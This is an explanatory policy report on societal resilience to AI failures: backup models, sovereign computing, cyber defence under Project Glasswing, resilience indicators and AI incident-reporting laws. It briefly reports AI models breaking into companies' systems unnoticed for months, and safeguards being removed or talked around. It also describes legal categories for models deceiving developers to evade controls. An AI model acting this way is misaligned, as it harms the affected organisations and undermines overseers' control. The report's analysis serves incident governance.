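An organisation can also keep an open-weight model on its own computers as a backup. The backup is dependable because nobody can withdraw a copy that the organisation has already downloaded. However, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) stresses that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. This loss of control makes misuse harder to stop.

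The best open-weight models are some months behind the leading closed ones, which matters little for sorting calls but much more for defending a network against the newest attacks. The bigger drawback is the expense of hardware that sits idle most of the year. A customer can avoid this by renting computers only when it needs to run the model, but it has no backup if it rents them from the cloud that has just failed.

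#### Stress tests and oversight of suppliers

Organisations can't easily find out which dependencies they share. Forty banks might each have a sound plan to move to the same backup cloud, which has room for only ten of them. A regulator can discover this with a stress test in which every bank has to say what it would do if a given provider was unavailable for three days. Such tests take a lot of specialists' time, and the results would be valuable to an attacker.

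Financial regulators have gone furthest in turning these ideas into law. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, test their systems, assess whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and have exit plans for services that support critical functions. These duties can cover an AI model just as they cover other digital services.

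DORA also lets European authorities oversee the suppliers themselves. In November 2025 they published a first list of 19 critical providers, which included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The authorities can inspect these companies and penalise them for withholding information. When they find weaknesses, they issue recommendations, and if a supplier ignores these, national regulators can as a last resort make banks stop using it. That threat isn't very credible if the banks have no alternative supplier, so oversight of suppliers depends on the banks' exit plans being workable.

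The UK similarly has separate rules for banks and their major suppliers. Banks must identify their important services, set the maximum disruption each can tolerate, and show that they could stay within those limits in a severe but plausible event. Since January 2025, regulators have also been able to set resilience rules for major suppliers, but only for those the Treasury has designated as "critical third parties". A year later, a House of Commons committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any.

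Neither regime would have stopped the June withdrawal, because a European regulator can't overrule the US Commerce Department. They could only have made banks better prepared for it. Both cover only finance. The EU has a broader directive on critical entities for hospitals, water companies and other essential services. It requires the organisations that governments identify as critical to assess their risks and plan for recovery, including through alternative supply chains. This is closer to the duty missing from the AI Act, though it does not specifically require an ambulance service to practise working without its AI model.

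### Does national computing capacity bring resilience?

After the June withdrawal, politicians in several countries called for "sovereign AI", meaning national or European control over models, data and computing. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that whoever controls AI infrastructure can switch it off, and Arthur Mensch of Mistral gave the same warning in New Delhi. The European Commission had already proposed a package on 3 June that aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Nolan reports that the package targets an estimated €422 billion of investment in chips, cloud, AI and open-source software over a decade. The Commission has not confirmed where the money will come from.

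One objection is that Europe would fill these data centres with imported chips. A country that can't make chips seems only to replace one foreign dependence with another.

The objection is partly wrong, because losing access to a foreign online model disrupts services much faster than losing access to new foreign chips. A foreign company can switch off an online model in an afternoon. Chips already in the country would keep working if a foreign government stopped exports. If a tenth of them failed each year and none were replaced, about 73% would still work after three years (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). The country would fall behind and could have trouble getting software updates and spare parts, but its national capacity would decline gradually, giving hospitals years to adapt.

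This works only if the country controls more than the data centre. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), an advisory note, supports more European computing but warns that hosting data and computing in France would not prevent American services from being cut off from abroad. It also warns that new data centres in France will do little for independence if American companies use most of them. To keep services running after an order like the one in June, a country needs a model it can run without the developer's permission and people who know how to run it.

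National capacity also does not protect services against disasters at home. In the Gulf, the customers worst off were those whose data had to stay in the country, because the sites that still worked were abroad. A government that banned foreign backups for the sake of sovereignty would protect its hospitals against an American order but leave them exposed to a drone strike, a flood or a failure of the national grid.

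| Arrangement | A foreign government orders a cut-off | Attack or power failure at home | Chip exports stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign company's model, running abroad | Can stop within hours | Continues if networks still work | Little immediate effect |
| Foreign company's model, running at home | Can stop within hours | May stop | Little immediate effect |
| Open-weight or domestic model on nationally controlled computers | Continues | May stop | Continues, with capacity shrinking over years |
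| The same, with a second copy in an allied country | Continues | Continues from the second copy | Continues, with capacity shrinking over years |

The last arrangement is the most resilient of the four, although it depends on the ally's cooperation. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has proposed that the EU pool computing with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Such a pool could hold the second copies. Christian suggests that governments may eventually have to amend data residency laws to allow foreign backups.

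Cost is the strongest argument against full independence. Many European companies choose AI on performance and price, and Raconteur quotes the German software company SAP as saying that "fully localized infrastructure may be neither feasible nor desirable". Supporters of buying European reply that local suppliers will stay small and expensive until somebody buys from them. That may be true, but it is an argument about industrial policy. A hospital that moves to a weaker model today gets worse performance immediately, while any gain in resilience depends on those suppliers succeeding.

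The Commission's proposal is less strict than its critics on either side imply. Its purchasing rules apply directly only to the public sector, and only around 10% of cloud contracts would carry a strong sovereignty standard. The economist Cristina Caffarra, who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble", according to Nolan. But 10% could be enough for resilience if it covered critical services such as emergency dispatch, hospital records and control of the power grid.

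Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, argues that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models and ask whether closing a gap of a few percentage points justifies the cost of a race. Her argument is especially strong for backups, because keeping essential services going for a few weeks takes far less computing than training a rival to the leading American models. In normal times, a government could let researchers use the machines reserved for backup, provided their work stops when a hospital needs the capacity.

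## How can a society limit harm when AI safeguards fail?

When criminals misuse a working AI model, a society can limit the harm by making dangerous uses harder, stopping them from succeeding, or repairing the damage quickly. Fallbacks that keep a service running when its AI stops do much less for the victims of misuse. Most of the measures available against misuse come from cybersecurity, public health and disaster management, and there is little evidence on how well they work for AI. Some of the best evidence is from 2026, when defenders with early access to a powerful model found flaws in open-source software much faster than programmers fixed them.

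### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe five steps between a new AI capability and serious harm:

1. Development: a developer creates the capability.
2. Diffusion: it becomes available to users.
3. Use: somebody uses it in a way that could cause harm, on purpose or by accident.
4. Initial harm: the use has a first harmful result.
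5. Impact: that result leads to further damage, such as deaths or economic losses.

For example, a criminal might use a model to write emails that trick particular employees of an arms manufacturer into giving up their passwords. The initial harm occurs when the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact comes later, if the criminal sells the files to a hostile state that copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses.

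Much of the effort to manage the risks of advanced AI goes into the first two steps, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests or banning customers who break the rules. Adaptation means reducing the harm from the remaining three steps, taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. Bernardi and colleagues compare this to climate policy, where countries both cut emissions and prepare for the warming that happens anyway.

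They give several reasons not to rely on the first two steps alone, one of which is that training gets cheaper. The computing power to train GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Rules for every model above a fixed level of capability would therefore apply to more and more small developers, and eventually perhaps to private individuals.

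People who have a model's weights can often remove its safeguards cheaply, and those without the weights can often get around them with cleverly worded requests. Weights can also leak, as Meta's Llama did when it appeared online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. Even safeguards that work limit legitimate uses, because a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to students and medical researchers as well as to terrorists.

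Adaptation has three parts. Avoidance reduces harmful use by making it harder or by credibly threatening to punish it. Defence reduces the chance that harmful use leads to the initial harm. Remedy reduces the impact after that harm. The arms manufacturer could avoid some attacks by keeping its employees' names and contact details private. It could defend itself by training staff to recognise suspicious emails and requiring a colleague's approval to open the most sensitive files. As a remedy prepared in advance, it could keep some false documents on its servers so that a buyer could not trust what the criminal had stolen.

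### An attack on a water company

The earlier example, in which a criminal group uses a model to break into a water company and shut down its pumps, shows how the parts work together. Bernardi and colleagues discuss attacks on critical infrastructure in general, and most of their suggestions apply to this case.

The model's developer could have trained it to refuse such requests or offered it only to vetted customers. But if the model is open-weight and the group has removed its safeguards, neither the developer nor a regulator can take it back.

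A company can disconnect its pump controls from the public internet to avoid an attack, which leaves attackers much less to probe. Governments can agree to track and prosecute attackers across borders. Deterring small groups this way is probably the weaker measure, since they are harder to hold accountable than states and may fear retaliation less.

The company can use AI to look for flaws in its own software and patch them before the group finds them. It can monitor its network for intruders and exchange warnings with other utilities. It can also separate the office network from the pumps, so that a stolen email password is not enough to turn off the water.

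If the pumps stop anyway, engineers run them by hand while colleagues restore the control software from offline copies. Tankers bring water to hospitals, and a compensation scheme spreads the cost so that the households and businesses without water do not bear all of it. All of these measures depend on preparation, since engineers cannot learn to run a pumping station by hand during an attack.

Whether a measure is a defence or a remedy depends on which event is treated as the initial harm. Separating the networks is a remedy if the initial harm is the break-in, because it limits what the intruders can do next, but a defence if the initial harm is the pumps stopping. Bernardi and colleagues therefore advise choosing one use, harm or impact first and working out the other steps from there.

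A simple model shows how the measures combine. Let *n* be the number of serious attacks a year, *p* the chance that an attack stops the pumps, and *d* the damage when it does, in household-days without water. The expected damage per year is:

$$H=n\times p\times d$$

Suppose there are two attacks a year, each with a 5% chance of success, and each successful attack leaves 50,000 households without water for four days, or 200,000 household-days. The expected annual damage is then *H* = 2 × 0.05 × 200,000 = 20,000 household-days. Avoidance lowers the number of attacks (*n*), defence lowers their chance of success (*p*), and remedy lowers the damage from each success (*d*). Halving any one of these halves the expected damage, and halving all three reduces it to an eighth, or 2,500 household-days.

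Now suppose that better AI leads to eight attacks a year and doubles their chance of success to 10%. Expected damage rises to 160,000 household-days. If the engineers can restore the water by hand within one day instead of four, the damage falls back to 40,000, and restoring it by hand works whatever flaw the attackers used. Remedies tend to stay useful when methods of attack change, which makes them attractive to a company that can't predict what the next model will be able to do.

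They are much less useful when the initial harm is irreversible. If the attackers poisoned the water instead of stopping it, tankers would not help people who had already drunk it.

Bernardi and colleagues offer their measures as examples to help with brainstorming and make no claims about how well each one works. They want societies to keep repeating a cycle of assessing the risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and measuring the results. For them, resilience is the capacity to keep doing this. They point out that society took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI changes much faster than cigarettes.

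### Measures for particular risks

Bengio and colleagues list more measures in the societal resilience section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They use "adapt" more narrowly than Bernardi and colleagues do, for changes that make a society less vulnerable to future shocks. Their "resist" measures cover most of what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance and defence, and their "absorb" and "recover" measures are mostly remedies.

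| Risk | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical attacks | Screen DNA orders and customers | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine | Stockpiles of vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Stronger international rules on biosecurity |
| Cyberattacks | Stronger logins, regular searches for flaws | Isolate infected machines, switch to backups | Restore systems from offline copies | Incentives for good security, incident reports |
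| Fake media and manipulation | Media literacy, labels on AI-made content | Detect and label fakes as they spread | Corrections and notices to those affected | Legal liability for undisclosed fakes |
| Several risks at once | Public education, outside audits, simulations | People who can take over from failing AI | Tested response plans | Insurance and new standards |

DNA screening can limit harm even if an AI model gives an attacker good instructions for building a virus, because the model can't supply the genetic material and the attacker may need to buy it. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. However, an attacker can look for a seller that doesn't screen.

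Media literacy programmes teach people what AI can fake and where it tends to go wrong. How well they work depends on their audience's language, income and circumstances, so a programme that succeeds in one country may not work in another. Advice about spotting fakes goes out of date as the fakes improve, but habits such as calling a relative back before sending money should last longer.

Human oversight is meant to keep critical functions going when an AI system makes errors or behaves unexpectedly. It requires more than a person who approves the system's decisions. Bernardi and colleagues warn of "automation bias", the tendency to defer to a machine. Supervisors may also lose skills they no longer use, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggests, and then be unable to notice an error or take over.

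Bengio and colleagues conclude that current efforts are "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are still at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most of the measures work against AI, and the examples in the table come from earlier risks that did not involve AI.

Research on disasters, climate, health and business suggests that building resilience can make societies less vulnerable to technological failures and help them recover. How far this applies to AI probably depends on the risk. A water company whose pumps have stopped needs the same things whether a person or an AI model found the flaw that caused the failure, so past experience should be a good guide. It is a worse guide to campaigns of fake videos, which AI can produce in enormous numbers and tailor to each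 viewer.

Weak incentives are another obstacle, alongside the lack of evidence. A DNA company that screens its orders pays for a benefit that everyone shares. Similarly, AI developers bear only part of the cost of the harm their products may cause. Both therefore have reasons to spend too little on resilience, and known spending on it is tiny compared with investment in AI.

### Why the Singapore Consensus added resilience

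*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out a research agenda that came from a meeting of scientists in May and appeared in July. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei, who took part as individuals.

The 2025 edition divided research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling them after release. All three concern the AI system itself. The 2026 edition added societal resilience as a fourth area because growing numbers of misuse cases and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough.

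Three developments supported this decision. New models had increased the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Several developers could no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models would help somebody make biological weapons. Open-weight models were only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If a dangerous capability will be freely available within a year, limiting access mostly gives society time to prepare.

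Casper and Mindermann ask for three kinds of research on resilience. The largest part is on how to monitor who uses large amounts of computing power, how models spread, where a piece of content or a modified model came from, and how much AI companies use AI to build its successors. Many of these methods are imperfect but can still be useful. People can remove a watermark from an image, just as criminals can avoid leaving fingerprints, but fingerprints still help detectives.

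AI agents increasingly deal with each other online. Researchers could develop identity credentials and reputation systems so that people can trace what an agent did and who is responsible for it. Societies could also prepare for incidents and recovery with defensive AI tools, faster ways to patch critical infrastructure, worldwide screening of DNA orders, and shared incident reports.

The chapter on societal resilience is mostly about monitoring AI, with only one line on institutions' ability to recover from disruption, which is a little odd given its subject. This is partly because the agenda covers only technical research on AI safety, which excludes measures such as a water company's plan to run its pumps by hand. Casper and Mindermann also acknowledge that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so more research would not have been enough without stronger incentives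 to use those methods.

There is a good argument for building resilience now. People usually become resilient through trial and error, but the worst disasters offer few chances to try again, so the best way to practice is on smaller problems of the same type. One proposal is to treat the wave of AI-assisted hacking in 2026 as preparation for more capable models.

### Who benefits more, attackers or defenders?

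A tool that finds software flaws can help both programmers who want to fix them and criminals who want to exploit them. The offence-defence balance is the relative advantage between attackers and defenders. When it shifts towards defence, harm becomes less likely or less severe. Bengio and colleagues warn that research on defensive AI can accidentally shift the balance towards attackers.

The balance between attack and defence differs between fields. One cited study suggests that biology already favours the attacker and that AI may make this worse. One plausible reason is that people are much harder to protect than software. A company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it.

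Defenders have some advantages in software. They can examine their own code before releasing it, and one fix can protect every user who installs it. In 2025 Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws, reportedly helped stop attackers from exploiting one. AI may also make it much cheaper to rewrite old, insecure code in safer programming languages.

Attackers have the advantage that a single flaw may be enough. Suppose a program has *m* unpatched flaws that would each let an attacker in, and the attacker has a chance *q* of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is:

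$$P=1-(1-q)^m$$

With 100 flaws and a 1% chance of finding each, the attacker's chance of success, *P*, is about 63%. If the programmers fix 75 of the flaws, *P* drops to 22%. But if AI raises the attacker's chance of finding each remaining flaw to 4%, *P* rises back to 64%. The fixes only offset the attacker's improvement, but without them *P* would have risen to 98%.

How well a society limits harm depends on how many flaws defenders fix before attackers get equally good tools. Early access to a new model is one way to give defenders more time.

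### Cyber defence in 2026

Anthropic (2026) tried this approach on 7 April, when it announced Project Glasswing. The company had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but did not release the model to the public.

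#### What defenders found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reported that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners told Anthropic they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

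Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were serious. If the same share of the unchecked ones were serious, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

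One vulnerability was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. An attacker could have exploited it to forge the digital certificates that identify websites, and then set up a fake bank site that looked genuine to visitors. The library's maintainers have since fixed the vulnerability.

#### Whether patching kept pace

By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that period had only just begun. Some patch flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Maintainers, often volunteers, were also already overloaded with bug reports, including many low-quality ones that others had generated with AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

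The security company VulnCheck has used Anthropic's public records to follow the Glasswing project. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gave the figures for early September, and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) updated them in November.

| Open-source findings | September | November | Change |
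|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Listed publicly | 2,736 | 7,349 | +4,613 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 | +15 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,654 | +1,652 |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 419 | +174 |

In about two months, the total grew by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes grew by 15. The share of publicly listed findings that had been fixed fell from about 7% to 3%. At that rate, maintainers would need decades to clear the list.

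The comparison with the total is somewhat unfair because Anthropic had not yet reported most of its findings to maintainers. But the 90-day period no longer explains the delay, since it had ended by late August for all 530 serious flaws that maintainers knew about in May. Even if all 217 fixes in November were for those flaws, maintainers would have fixed only 41% of them.

Some reports also created work without making anything safer. The programmers who maintain curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe security flaws.

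The open-source figures don't cover proprietary software. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, accepts some of VulnCheck's criticism but points out that outsiders can't see the vulnerabilities that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Anthropic's records may also be out of date, since the company did not update them between May and early September.

Companies that fix their own code seem to have been much faster. Besides Mozilla's 271 fixes, Anthropic reported that business customers had used one of its public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies had paid staff and did not need to persuade an outside volunteer to make the change. Open-source projects therefore mostly lack people to check reports and write patches, and a model that is better at finding flaws would worsen that shortage.

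Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* set out a plan to move the company's support steadily from finding flaws towards reporting and fixing them and getting the patches to users. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that Anthropic merged the project into a wider scheme with three levels of access in October, and that experts still considered repair the bottleneck.

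#### How long the head start lasted

Defenders had little time. The dispute over Fable 5 showed that by June a newer model that could find at least minor flaws was already on public sale. If open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind, one as capable as Mythos Preview should arrive between July 2026 and April 2027.

A patch can also help attackers. Changes to open-source code are public, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw and then target users who have not installed it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working attacks. If he is right, keeping a flaw secret until a patch is ready protects users less, and they have to install the patch faster.

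It is difficult for a water company to fix a flaw in its control software before attackers exploit it. The software may contain open-source parts, in which case a fix has to pass from a volunteer to the software's supplier and then to the company, which has to test it before installing it on machines that run pumps. Attackers can start as soon as the volunteer publishes the fix.

It is unclear how much harm Glasswing has prevented. VulnCheck counted 442 flaws in the public catalogue that named Anthropic as the finder, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting only two of them. Patches may have arrived in time, or attackers may have had easier targets. Both main sources of figures have commercial interests, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells information about flaws.

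Early access helped defenders who could make their own repairs. It did much less for volunteer maintainers and anyone who relies on their code. A government that wanted to improve the offence-defence balance in software would probably do better to fund maintainers than more scanning.

### How to measure a society's resilience

The patching figures measure one defence against one kind of attack. Gandhi and colleagues try to assess the resilience of whole countries with their Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which divides it into vulnerability, coping capacity and adaptive capacity. Nobody can observe these directly, so the framework uses measurable indicators that should be related to each one. For cyberattacks, reliance on digital services indicates vulnerability, the speed with which people install patches indicates coping capacity, and the supply of future security specialists indicates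 adaptive capacity.

#### The trial on Australia

The data for Australia came from government publications, international rankings and academic studies. The results include:

| Capacity | Indicator | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 (OECD average 4.6) |
| Vulnerability | Businesses with at least 10 staff that had cyber incidents | 30.5% (OECD average 19.5%) |
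| Coping | Software developers on the website GitHub, as a proxy for security specialists | 1.8 million (19th in the world) |
| Coping | Hospitals in a small Queensland survey that had trained for chemical or biological incidents in the past year | 2 of 6 |
| Adaptive | Government bodies that met required cybersecurity practices in 2024 | 15% |
| Adaptive | Legal requirement to screen synthetic DNA before sale | None |

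Besides the gap in medical stockpiles, Gandhi and colleagues found room for improvement in DNA screening, emergency training, and government cybersecurity. They did not calculate an overall score, which would have required deciding how much weight to give hospital beds relative to cybersecurity.

The indicators need careful interpretation. Most developers on GitHub do not work in security, so their number is a weak proxy. A high rate of reported cyber incidents may mean that a country suffers more attacks or that its businesses are better at noticing them. Much of the health data came from an index published in 2021.

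Indicators of a country's preparedness sometimes conflict, so how well prepared it looks can depend on which one an assessor uses. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, puts Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of the country's government bodies met their own government's requirements.

The trial also left out loss of control over AI because the definitions were not yet good enough to measure a country's preparedness for it.

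#### The trial on Microsoft

Simons and colleagues adapted the framework to companies that supply AI agents, asking how a company's decisions affect society's resilience. They drew up 16 indicators, mainly from an existing list of expert recommendations on managing agents' risks. Vulnerability indicators include how widely the company's agents are used and how much they can do without approval. Coping indicators include ways to halt an agent and repair the harm it has done. Adaptive indicators include outside testing and public reports of incidents.

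The researchers chose Microsoft because it sells agents on a large scale and publishes an unusual amount about how it manages them. They searched 21 of its public documents for 306 keywords, read the matching passages, kept the 142 that were relevant, and assessed what each one committed the company to.

Microsoft's documents were strongest where resilience also helps sell products, such as giving every agent a verifiable identity, testing its abilities and offering security tools. They were weaker on limits set in advance, obligations to shut agents down in an emergency, repairing harm to other people, and disclosing incidents, where a firm promise could be costly. Microsoft classed many of the riskiest uses as "sensitive", which led to an internal notification instead of a ban. Its guidance also left customers with much of the responsibility for using agents safely.

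The number of passages on a topic was a poor guide to how much the company had promised. Risk thresholds had the most passages, with 25, and repairing errors was also near the top, with 15. Yet firm limits and help for people harmed by agents were among the weak points. Ranking companies by keyword counts alone would therefore reward those that write about a problem at length.

Simons and colleagues present the trial as a demonstration, not a verdict on Microsoft. They could not check whether the company does what its documents describe, or whether it has unpublished safeguards. They have not yet tested whether different people would classify the same passages the same way. A company can also manage its own risks very well while selling something that harms society; their example is a tobacco company that thrives in recessions.

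#### Do the indicators predict anything?

Neither trial tested whether a country or company that scores better on the indicators suffers less harm. Gandhi and colleagues describe their choice of indicators as illustrative and call for better evidence of how AI causes harm, so that others can choose stronger indicators. Simons and colleagues suggest comparing scores on their indicators with databases of AI incidents, to see whether companies that score better have fewer or milder incidents.

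Comparing companies by the number of incidents they report could easily mislead. Companies that are open about their failures would appear to have more of them. A company with a million customers will also have more incidents than one with a hundred, however careful it is.

A better test for countries would be a shock that hits many of them at once, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which cost Australia more than A$1 billion. Researchers could score countries on data from before the update, then compare how much service each lost and how soon it returned. They would need to allow for how widely each country used the software, and for wealth, because rich countries tend to have better scores and more engineers. Even a clear result would apply only to outages, and might not help predict how countries would cope with a biological attack.

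Governments can learn more without waiting for a disaster. A regulator could ask a water company to run its pumps by hand for a day and count the households that lose supply. This would test only one company and one kind of failure, but it would measure the service itself instead of a proxy for it.

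## What should happen during and after a major AI incident?

When an AI system causes serious harm, somebody has to notice it, warn the people who can act, contain the problem, keep essential services going, repair the damage, find the cause and pass on the lessons. Legislators have concentrated on warning people. The EU and California both require some developers to report serious incidents, but the EU has postponed much of its scheme, and California's reporting threshold is so high that the best-known incidents of 2026 probably fall below it. Detection can take far longer than reporting. Anthropic took months to notice that its models had broken into real companies' systems, then three days to tell those companies.

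### Who acts at each stage

In the earlier pharmacy chain example, an AI agent that fills orders starts to confuse two units of measurement after an update. A pharmacist or a patient may well notice a wrong dose before the developer does. The developer can monitor what the agent writes but may never see the harm that results, a problem that *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes for agents in general. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. It also finds that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, such as a wrong dose that the pharmacist catches in time.

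The pharmacy then has to report the incident to the developer, and every other chain running the same update needs to hear about it that day. Reporting laws mostly direct reports to a regulator instead. California's emergency office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and state agencies, but the state's reporting law has no procedure for warning other users.

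To contain the problem, the pharmacy can stop using the agent immediately, and the developer can withdraw the update for all users. If neither acts, a regulator may be able to order them to. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes containment from removing the threat, because lifting containment too early restores the original danger. The paper is about catastrophic loss of control, but a pharmacy would make the same mistake if it switched the agent back on before the developer had fixed it.

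Meanwhile, the pharmacy's managers have to keep supplying medicines with whatever fallback they have already prepared, because an official who orders a suspension can't create one for them on the day.

Recovery takes longer than the software repair, since somebody has to find every patient who received a wrong dose. The pharmacy has the dispensing records and the developer has the agent's logs, so they have to work together. The European Commission's reporting form includes an "end date" for the incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that this could mean the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

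After a major AI incident, the developer has most of the evidence about the cause and a strong interest in what an investigation concludes. Under a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to preserve data and documents, and it can enter their premises and question their staff. In the main American cases of 2026, outside investigators had only the access the companies agreed to give them.

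Learning from incidents is probably the least organised part of incident response. There is no agreed rule on whether the same fault at ten pharmacies counts as one incident or ten, so it is hard to tell from the public databases whether a problem is growing.

### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

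For high-risk systems, Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A week-long power cut may not qualify, since engineers can reverse it. The provider has at most 2 days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents.

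Providers have formally had to report incidents under Article 73 since August 2026, but the duty will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice on its draft guidance, gave August 2026 as the starting date for the duty. The amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, did not change that date, but it postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

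The same amendment also covers Article 15, on resilience, which does not apply yet either. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the high-risk rules will cover systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them after the new date. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes, so a public ambulance service could wait almost four more years for a compliant system.

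Under Article 55 of the Act, developers of general-purpose models classed as posing "systemic risk" have had to report serious incidents to the AI Office since August 2025. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that organisations that only use these models have no such duty. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The Code sets the same deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days and adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. The Commission has also published a form for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

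California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text on Counsel Stack. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Brookings notes that the state's attorney general enforces the law.

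Sidhu and colleagues list what counts as a critical safety incident. Theft of a model's weights, tampering with them or loss of control over the model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes such a risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Deception is the only category that requires no actual harm. It covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

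If the pharmacy agent's errors killed ten patients, the developer would probably not have to report the deaths in California, because a mistake with units is hard to describe as loss of control. In the EU, the deaths would clearly make this a serious incident, provided the AI Act covers the system or its underlying model. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

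The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework is voluntary and sets no minimum severity. It is mainly a shared set of questions, which cover causes in more depth than the Commission's form does. They include whether people relied too much on the system, whether somebody misused it, and whether several AI systems were interacting. If countries adopted the framework, their reports would be easier to compare.

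| Scheme | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Serious harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority; the AI Office for some systems | Little practical effect before December 2027 |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches under the Code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | AI Office | Yes |
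| California | Catastrophic harm; injury or death from loss of control or weight theft; some deception | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or similar if danger is imminent | Yes |
| OECD framework | Harm of any severity to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | None | Nobody in particular | Voluntary |

The legal deadlines for reporting an incident start when the developer learns of it. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore meet every deadline and still report an incident months after it happened.

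### Powers to suspend a service

European authorities can restrict an AI system or order its withdrawal or recall. This power now mostly belongs to the AI Office when the same company makes both the application and the underlying model. If a national authority suspects a breach and asks the AI Office to step in, the office has up to four months to say whether it will. It can answer sooner, but a regulator dealing with a medical AI system that gives wrong doses would want an answer the same day.

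In June 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. These controls are a poor basis for emergency suspensions because their legal footing is uncertain. A power designed for emergency suspensions would specify who can order one, on what evidence, for how long and with what right of appeal.

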